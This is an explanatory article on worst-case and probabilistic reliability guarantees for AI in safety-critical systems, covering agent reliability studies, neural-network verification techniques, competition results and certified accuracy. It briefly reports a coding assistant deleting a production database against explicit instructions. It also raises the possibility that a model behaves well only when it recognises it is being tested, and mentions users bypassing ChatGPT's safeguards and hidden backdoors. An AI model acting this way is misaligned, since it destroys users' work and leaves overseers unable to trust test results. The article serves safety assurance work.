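# Worst-Case and Probabilistic Guarantees for the Reliability of AI in Safety-Critical Systems

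## What a reliability guarantee says that a benchmark score does not

The failure of a safety-critical system can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Standard examples are railway signalling, flight controls and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Engineers must produce evidence that such a system will work before anyone relies on it. Machine learning fits this practice badly because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that a programmer wrote and a reviewer can check. Nobody can tell from a network's millions or billions of numerical weights what it will do with a new input. Developers still want neural networks to steer cars, keep aircraft apart and read medical scans, and want agents (language models that act through software tools) to do work with real consequences. What can anyone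 promise about such a system, and what evidence would support the promise?

The usual evidence that a machine learning model works is its score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test inputs with known correct answers. The score is often the model's accuracy, the percentage of inputs it gets right. Accuracy is an average, so two models that each score 99% can fail in very different ways. The errors may be spread over all kinds of input or all involve pedestrians at night, and they may be trivial or lethal. If the model fails on the same inputs every time, an operator can send those inputs to a person, but this is not possible if the errors change from run to run. Benchmark inputs are also chosen in advance, whereas in use somebody may be searching for inputs that make the model fail.

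*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes failures of deployed systems. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists differing wrong answers to the same question.

A small error rate also grows with repetition. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the steps fail independently of one another, then the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the system would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Independence matters a great deal here. A 99% success rate per step means one failure per hundred steps on average. If all those failures fell in one task out of a hundred, 99 tasks would come out clean; if they fell one to a task, none would.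 (The sum also assumes that one bad step ruins the task. An agent that notices its mistakes and repairs them will do better.)

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably current models answer repeated questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers assembled 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. They put each question to 18 models six times and computed the chance that sixteen answers, four to each variant, would all be right. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the sixteen-answer measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single answer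 and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen.

Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to repeats of the same question are not independent, but its results on different variants in a family nearly are. The model was right 95.6% of the time on one try, so sixteen independent answers would all be right about 49% of the time, far below the measured 80.5%. Most of the difference comes from repeats, which tend to be all right or all wrong. Four repeats were all right 93.8% of the time, against 84% under independence. Assuming independence only between variants predicts 77.4% for the whole family, three points under the measurement. Failure on one question is therefore weak evidence that the model will fail a near-copy with the names changed or the objects moved, which makes it hard to identify and exclude a risky kind of question in advance. Different models often fail the same question. In one family of spatial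 puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which weakens the case for relying on one model to catch another's mistakes.

These results don't estimate how often the models would fail in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong. (People scored 90.8% on the original question in each family, with one attempt each.) This is close to what Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls debug testing, in which the tester looks for failures and favours hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often it will fail.

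A system can have many known faults and still be highly reliable. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

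### The two forms of guarantee

Anyone who offers a guarantee must specify in advance which inputs it covers and what must be true of the output. The guarantee is then either worst-case or probabilistic.

| | Worst-case guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For every x in X, the property holds. | With x drawn from D, the property fails with probability at most p. |
| Scope | A set of inputs, X | A distribution of inputs, D |
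| Failures it permits | None inside X | A share of up to p |

In both, x stands for a single input, such as a camera frame, a set of sensor readings or a user's question. The property is a precise condition on what the system does with x, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards the other aircraft. X is the set of inputs the proof covers, regardless of how often each occurs, such as every combination of distance, bearing and speed within given limits. D is a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs, and p is an upper limit on the probability of failure when inputs follow D.

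A worst-case guarantee can yield a probabilistic one. Suppose a proof covers X, and in service a fraction q of the inputs falls outside X. Everything inside passes and anything outside might fail, so the probability of failure is at most q. Nothing comparable works in the other direction. However small p is, some inputs may still fail, and a person who picks the input instead of drawing it from D can pick a failing one every time. (Researchers call an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs an adversarial example.)

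Both kinds of guarantee have practical limits. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that the tools for worst-case proofs struggle with large models and need assumptions about the environment. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but these can miss rare events and depend on an input distribution that may not match the real one.

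### Failures, demands and confidence

Either guarantee needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a failure is any departure from it. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the sixteen-answer measure by 4.4 points. A hospital might well prefer a diagnostic model that declines doubtful scans, and would write its specification so that declining them is not a failure.

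A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. For a reactor shutdown system that means one dangerous condition in the plant. For a customer-service model, Zhao suggests, it might be a whole billing dispute that runs over several messages, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the idea to groups of language-model agents, treats one complete input to the workflow as a demand. The operational profile is the distribution of situations the system meets in use, so it takes the place of D. Together these give the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn demand:

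PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands. P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. For a language model, which may answer the same question differently each time, F(x) is the probability that it fails on x.

One system can therefore have different reliabilities depending on the questions it is given. Zhao mentions an assessment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would answer about 87% correctly, compared with about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

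Some systems, such as autopilots, run continuously instead of responding to separate demands. Engineers describe their reliability by a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours.

Testers cannot observe these quantities directly and must estimate them from a finite number of trials. Because luck affects which trials they get, a bound from testing needs a confidence level, which is how often the method would produce a true bound if the whole exercise were repeated. Zhao's example of a complete claim concerns a billing assistant. The operator accepts a given version only if, at 95% confidence, the upper bound on its probability of serious failure in one conversation is below 2.5%. The 95% is a property of the test method, which would give a true bound in at least 95 of 100 repetitions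 on average, provided that the test demands come from the right operational profile and are independent. Two thousand conversations that share customers and software faults can provide far less information than two thousand unrelated ones.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular test. Reliability, in the engineering sense, is the probability that a system does what its specification requires under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of demands. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, for example through fog on a lens, a reworded instruction or a deliberate attack. Safety is how well the system avoids causing harm. A train that halts at every signalling fault is fairly safe even though it is unreliable, and a controller can be unsafe because it reliably carries out a dangerous specification.

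Improving one measure of reliability need not improve the others. A Stanford team funded by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tested more than 500 image-recognition models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar data, the ability to spot unfamiliar data, and resistance to tampered images. Almost every change to the training improved one measure and did little for the rest. The main exception was starting from a model already trained broadly on other data. That is now ordinary practice, so the result mainly describes older training methods.

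Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied the separation to agents. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge reliability, and arrived at four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
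| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and interfaces, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent solves, and a combined score (the Brier score) |
| Safety | Whether the agent keeps to its constraints, and how severe the harm is when it does not |

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The authors tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the authors used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The authors also had every instruction rephrased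 in five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public scoreboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

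That narrow range needs careful reading because the metrics are designed not to rise automatically with accuracy. The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. The least accurate agent on the scoreboard therefore gets 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. (A mistake in the preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older consistency figures are too low.) Such an index can show how orderly an agent's behaviour is, but it cannot be used as a probability of failure.

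Rabanser and colleagues write that the classical definition of reliability presupposes a clear notion of failure, an operational profile and bounded operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of the three. The disturbances in their study imitate natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5, already have successors, so the trend could have changed since.

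In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining errors stopped mattering for agents that act on their own where the stakes are high. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their own data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect slower progress, with each tenfold reduction in unreliability about as hard as the one before.

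All these measurements describe how systems have behaved in tests. Researchers who want a guarantee about how a system will behave the next time it is needed disagree over what to prove. Some want a proof that the required property holds for every permitted input. Others want a proven bound on the probability of failure in use, arguing that complex systems in an uncertain world seldom allow more. A third group would prove properties of the safeguards around the AI rather than of the AI itself. One such safeguard is a runtime monitor, a simple component that checks the AI's output during operation and can switch to a fallback.

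## The case for guarantees that cover every input

Developers usually find and fix a system's common failures early, so the failures left in a mature system are mostly rare, and random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a system fails on one demand in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random demands has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, yet a fleet that meets ten million demands a year will fail about ten times. A proof covers every input in its set X, including the rare ones that random testing would probably miss, whether they arise by chance or an attacker chooses them.

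Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this case at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They mainly criticise red-teaming, in which a developer has people attack a model before release. Red-teamers can find unsafe behaviour, but they can also miss serious cases. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues write that when people are actively trying to break a system, "there is always a risk that an adversary could be more competent" than the testers.

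Test results also go out of date. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make earlier safety records misleading. More worryingly, a model might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The authors accept that better testing and theory can strengthen empirical bounds. For example, if two redundant detectors each fail at most once in n cases, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Independence may be hard to achieve with AI models, though, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail the same question. The authors doubt that testing alone can ever be enough for the most capable systems.

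The historical comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the use of theory more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers work with safety margins and measured material strengths. The ChatGPT example shows that testing missed something, but it is also weak support for proof. Nobody could have proven ChatGPT safe, because nobody had precisely stated what it must not say.

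### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

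For a warehouse robot, the world model would contain its braking distance, the friction of the floor and the ways people might walk. The specification might be that the robot never touches a person while moving faster than a set speed. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of events allowed by the world model leads to such contact. Without the world model, a proof could only relate the robot's sensor readings to its motor commands, and could not show whether those commands would hurt anyone.

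People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving their behaviour partly unspecified. The world model then contains a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one. This cautious approach doesn't require an accurate theory of how people act, but it can make the proof impossible to obtain. For example, if the model allows a person to sprint at a robot from behind a shelf, the robot can't be guaranteed to avoid them.

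The authors rank both world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The lowest level for world models is having none. Above that come simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that experts have fully audited, then models formally derived from the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers already write narrow specifications routinely, such as that a drone must stay inside a safe region. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. Requiring the AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

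Despite its name, the proposal allows probabilistic guarantees as well as worst-case ones. Its definition includes a proven upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, and even an estimate of such a bound that converges on the correct value as computation increases. It excludes relying mainly on tests or informal argument. The proposal therefore overlaps with the view that a low, proven probability of failure is enough, and the two camps disagree partly about how to establish that probability.

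To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, the authors reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even if the proof is flawless. The authors also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That may be so, but people may not be able to read a model inside an AI, and the authors admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour. Their best reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others examine those assumptions.

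The verifier may also check an AI's output rather than the AI itself. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another of the seventeen authors, builds on this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He thinks people should use a powerful neural network to write ordinary programs with proofs of correctness, rather than assume that the network itself should be deployed. His group reported success rates of 27% in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, 44% in the programming language Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified software. He expected these rates to rise quickly. The approach suits tasks that a conventional program can do. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does, so for that kind of task a proof has to be about the network itself.

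### How a verifier proves something about a network

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication and addition, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps between layers. The commonest in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

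A network with two such units is enough to show the main methods. Let its input x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let its output be

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The specification is that y is at most 1.5. This holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove it without using that fact, through steps that would also work on a network with thousands of units.

**Exact encoding.** The verifier can translate the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and call its output h. The translation adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

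h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. With a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A standard solver can then look for the largest possible y. The example's two switches have four combinations of settings. If both are on or both are off, x and y must be zero. If only the first is on, y equals x, and if only the second is on, y equals −x. The largest value of y across the four cases is 1, so the property holds.

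Exact verification takes a lot of computation because k switches have up to 2ᵏ combinations. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative over X needs no switch, so the computation depends mainly on the remaining units, which researchers call unstable.

**Interval propagation** takes much less computation. It carries a lowest and a highest value for each unit from one layer to the next. In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. The 2 is a verified bound, meaning a limit that y never exceeds, but it is twice the true maximum, so the method can't prove that y is at most 1.5. The bound is too high because the method allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 together.

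**Linear bound propagation.** The verifier can keep track of that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The line above it runs from the point where z = l to the point where z = u, which gives

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property. In a deeper network, it substitutes linear bounds backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the original inputs, whose maximum over a box of inputs is easy to find. For the lower bound h ≥ αz, any α between 0 and 1 is valid, and a good choice can tighten the result considerably.

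The straight lines leave some slack at every unstable unit, and in a large network the slack can add up until the bound is useless. The verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each separately. If it splits the example at x = 0, then ReLU(−x) is zero throughout the right half and ReLU(x) is zero throughout the left half. Plain intervals now give y ≤ 1 on both halves, so even this crude method succeeds. A verifier can split the range of an input, as in this example, or split an unstable unit into its "on" and "off" cases. It keeps dividing the unresolved parts until it has proven the property for every part, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

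Most tools look for such a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common technique, projected gradient descent, starts from a permitted input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the output worse, without leaving X. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, this search would soon have found the counterexample x = 1.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of certainty

A sound verifier never declares a false property proven, and a complete verifier always reaches a yes or no, given enough time. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, which is why it failed to prove a true property in the example. Failing to prove a property is therefore different from disproving it, and many disappointing results in this field are only failures to prove. Branch and bound over ReLU units can be both sound and complete, because once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off,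 the remaining problem is linear and can be solved exactly.

Complete verification is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that does it quickly in every case could also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions by "or". A ReLU can express a clause. With true as 1 and false as 0, ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark built on this idea. Its networks have a single hidden layer, with one unit for each clause and two for each variable to exclude values between 0 and 1. Proving that no input produces a certain output then amounts to proving that no assignment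 satisfies all the clauses.

This rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless 3-SAT can also be solved quickly, but a particular network may still be quick to verify. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Difficulty thus depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes, so developers can train networks that are easy to verify.

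### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, such as a left turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

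In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a classic method for linear problems. It split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They wrote ten specifications for the ACAS Xu networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property covers continuous ranges of distance, angle and speed, and so infinitely many encounters. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

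The same networks are now an easy test for verifiers. Verifiers have competed at VNN-COMP each year since 2020 on a common set of problems, which include 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. The time limit is 116 seconds per pair. In 2025, three of the seven tools settled all 186, proving that the property holds for 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Each counterexample gives the developer an exact situation in which the network breaks its specification.

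Kaulen and colleagues ran the 2025 contest on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing if it reached no answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing raises a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. The organisers seldom know the true answer in advance, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers then rescaled the points so that every benchmark counted equally.

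The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team under Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. The team had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Its tool combines linear bounds, whose slopes α it tunes automatically, with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems on the main track, or 95%. NeuralSAT, which uses techniques from logic solvers, solved 2,437, and the French tool PyRAT solved 2,092. α,β-CROWN's rate falls to 92% if one large, easy benchmark is excluded, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems that it solved in full.

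The next year's contest had more tools and more benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems on the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Second place went to vibecheck, which solved 3,108 and gave no wrong answers on that track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that separate software can check, which would matter even more if AI routinely wrote the verifiers.

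A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and tries linear bounds, but never splits a problem into smaller ones. In 2026 it solved 1,551 problems, fewer than half as many as the winner. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

The table gives the number of problems that α,β-CROWN settled on some of the benchmarks, whether by proof or by counterexample.

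| Benchmark | What the property covers | Parameters | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advisories over ranges of encounters | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | Small changes to one image | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Small changes to one image | 0.9–1.7 million | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to one image | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
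| TinyImageNet | Small changes to one image | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | Changes to chosen pixels of one image | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

On TinyImageNet, vibecheck settled 178 problems in 2026, one more than α,β-CROWN. Two other tools reported much higher totals than the winner on the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer rows, but those totals are hard to trust. In 2025 NNV, which can fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees, reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100, but 19 of them conflicted with counterexamples once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there is unlikely to be exposed.

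The rows don't measure how often a property holds in general, because the designers of several benchmarks also removed the easy cases. A problem counts as settled if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Every traffic-sign problem settled in either year ended in a counterexample, so no tool has proven any of the 45 properties. Those networks restrict most of their weights to plus or minus one, which suits cheap hardware in cars.

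Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are over a thousand times smaller than VGG16, an older image classifier that, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the contest. Their designers had already cut them to two or three layers, yet more than a third of their problems remain unsolved. Transformers contain other nonlinear steps besides the ReLU, and each kind needs its own bounds. Only 18 properties are checked on VGG16, each for a single photograph. The mildest allows one pixel to change, and the broadest allows all 150,528 input values to change slightly. A result of 18 out of 18 shows that the tools can process a network of that size, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how the network will treat other photographs.

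Other properties are narrower still. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the network must keep recognising an object while the camera moves by up to about a hundredth of a millimetre. Broad properties are mostly limited to small networks with few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, for instance, the verifier must show that a safety certificate for a controller is valid in every state within the permitted limits. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all twelve problems in both years. The contest also includes power-grid networks, for which the tools bound the worst violation of physical limits.

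Faster computers won't remove one cause of this narrowness. *Science of Safe AI* points out that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which concern the meaning of an input, because they have no mathematical formula. Engineers can define "another aircraft straight ahead" by an angle and a distance, but nobody can write an equation that picks out every image of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore start with an image that a person has labelled and check whether small changes to its pixels can alter the network's answer. This property is called adversarial robustness, and it holds when no input within a stated distance of the original causes an error.

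### Certified accuracy

Researchers measure adversarial robustness over a test set with certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proven that no permitted change alters the answer. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, cats and lorries. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Under a limit of 2/255, an attacker may change each value by up to two, which people can hardly see.

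Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks. The team that trained those networks ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network and allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
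| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These are among the best results of their kind, and they are a long way from what a safety-critical system would need. With changes of two steps, the standard network has a proof for about two images in three. With changes of eight steps, which are still small, it has one for about one in three. (Randomised smoothing, another route to certified accuracy, adds noise to the input and gives a certificate that carries a small chance of error.)

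Certified training, which makes a network easy to verify from the start, also lowers its ordinary accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.54% here. MTL-IBP, the method used to train these six networks, penalises both the error on images that an attack has altered and the worst error that interval propagation can't exclude. The second penalty pushes the network towards functions on which crude bounds are tight. These functions are simpler than the ones it would otherwise learn, and they fit the images less well.

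Some of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy reflects the limits of the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images. If the network were robust on all of those images, its true figure would be 74.61%. The same calculation gives at most 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network could therbe the more robust of the two, but this is not currently known. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out without a result. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 35 days of machine time.

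Certified accuracy combines worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. For each certified image, the proof covers every change within the limit. The 66.04% is the share of images certified in a sample of 10,000, and it predicts how often a proof will succeed on new images only if they resemble those in the sample.

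## The case for a proven low probability of failure

Even the best of the certified networks lacks a proof for about a third of its test images, and each proof covers only slight changes to one image. Worst-case verification also gives only a yes or no answer. From a counterexample for an ACAS Xu network, an engineer can't tell whether aircraft would meet such an encounter every week or once in a million years. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to verification in general in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They argue that if a property can fail, an engineer needs to know how often it fails, and that most applications can tolerate a small probability of failure.

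*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. In embodied AI systems, such as self-driving cars and robots, an AI model controls a machine. The number of situations such a system might meet grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, such as road layout, weather and the behaviour of other drivers. Dangerous failures are also rare, so most of the data developers collect reveal little about them. Nobody has yet proved that a self-driving car will never crash. He, Fan and colleagues call a proven limit on the probability of failure "the most promising paradigm for guaranteeing the safety of scalable embodied AI systems".

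*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of machine learning. Developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so they usually have no complete specification for a network to satisfy. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional safety-critical program may contain no faults, but with neural networks, the authors write, "the failures are too easy to find". Some error can remain however good the training is. For example, if people disagree about whether a blurred shape is a pedestrian, no classifier can agree with all of them. The authors therefore want engineers to measure the safety of complex AI systems by the probability of failure, rather than look for an exact boundary between safe and unsafe operation.

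Requiring a proof that covers every situation can also make a system too cautious to be useful. The mathematical model of the system's surroundings has to include every unusual event, and in practice it then includes many that never happen. A warehouse robot that has to allow for all of them may be provably safe only when it barely moves.

Society already accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is low but not zero, and engineers rate a reactor's shutdown system by its probability of failure on demand. He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. For self-driving cars, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske,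 Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the car industry's standard ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency brake must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

These precedents are good reasons to accept a low probability of failure, but weaker evidence that anyone can establish one for a neural network. Bensalem and colleagues themselves attribute the very high reliability of some conventional systems to clear specifications and requirements, which machine learning models lack.

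### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues define two goals. Provable deterministic safety is a worst-case guarantee for a whole system:

S, Env ⊨ ∀x ∈ X, x is safe

Provable probabilistic safety replaces "every scenario" with a limit on the average:

S, Env ⊨ E[f(x)] < θ,  with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

S is the AI system and Env is its environment. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows from the facts on its left. A scenario x is a sequence of events, such as one drive through a junction, and X is the set of all scenarios. How often each scenario occurs depends on the system's behaviour, φ, and the environment's behaviour, π. The function f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't, so its average, E[f(x)], is the probability of failure. If each scenario is one demand, this is the probability of failure on demand. The threshold θ is the highest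 acceptable risk.

A developer who simulates a million drives and reports the share that end in a crash hasn't met this definition, because the result might be lucky and the simulator might differ from real roads. A proof must bound both errors. The developer may begin with a modest θ and lower it as the system improves. For people who react to the system or try to defeat it, the authors would assume the worst behaviour that domain knowledge and the law allow, rather than average behaviour.

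He et al. consider this approach as reliable as deterministic proof and almost as feasible as simulation. That rating is too generous, because a system that satisfies the probabilistic definition can still crash, and limits on the simulator's errors are hard to prove. Bensalem et al. concede that their statistical guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one and that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are missing.

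### Plain sampling

The simplest estimator draws demands at random from the operational profile and counts the failures. Suppose the system handles n independent demands without failing. If its true probability of failure were p, the chance of such a clean test would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a small number a, and makes the test long enough that a system with failure probability p or worse would pass with probability at most a:

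(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms gives the shortest sufficient test, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

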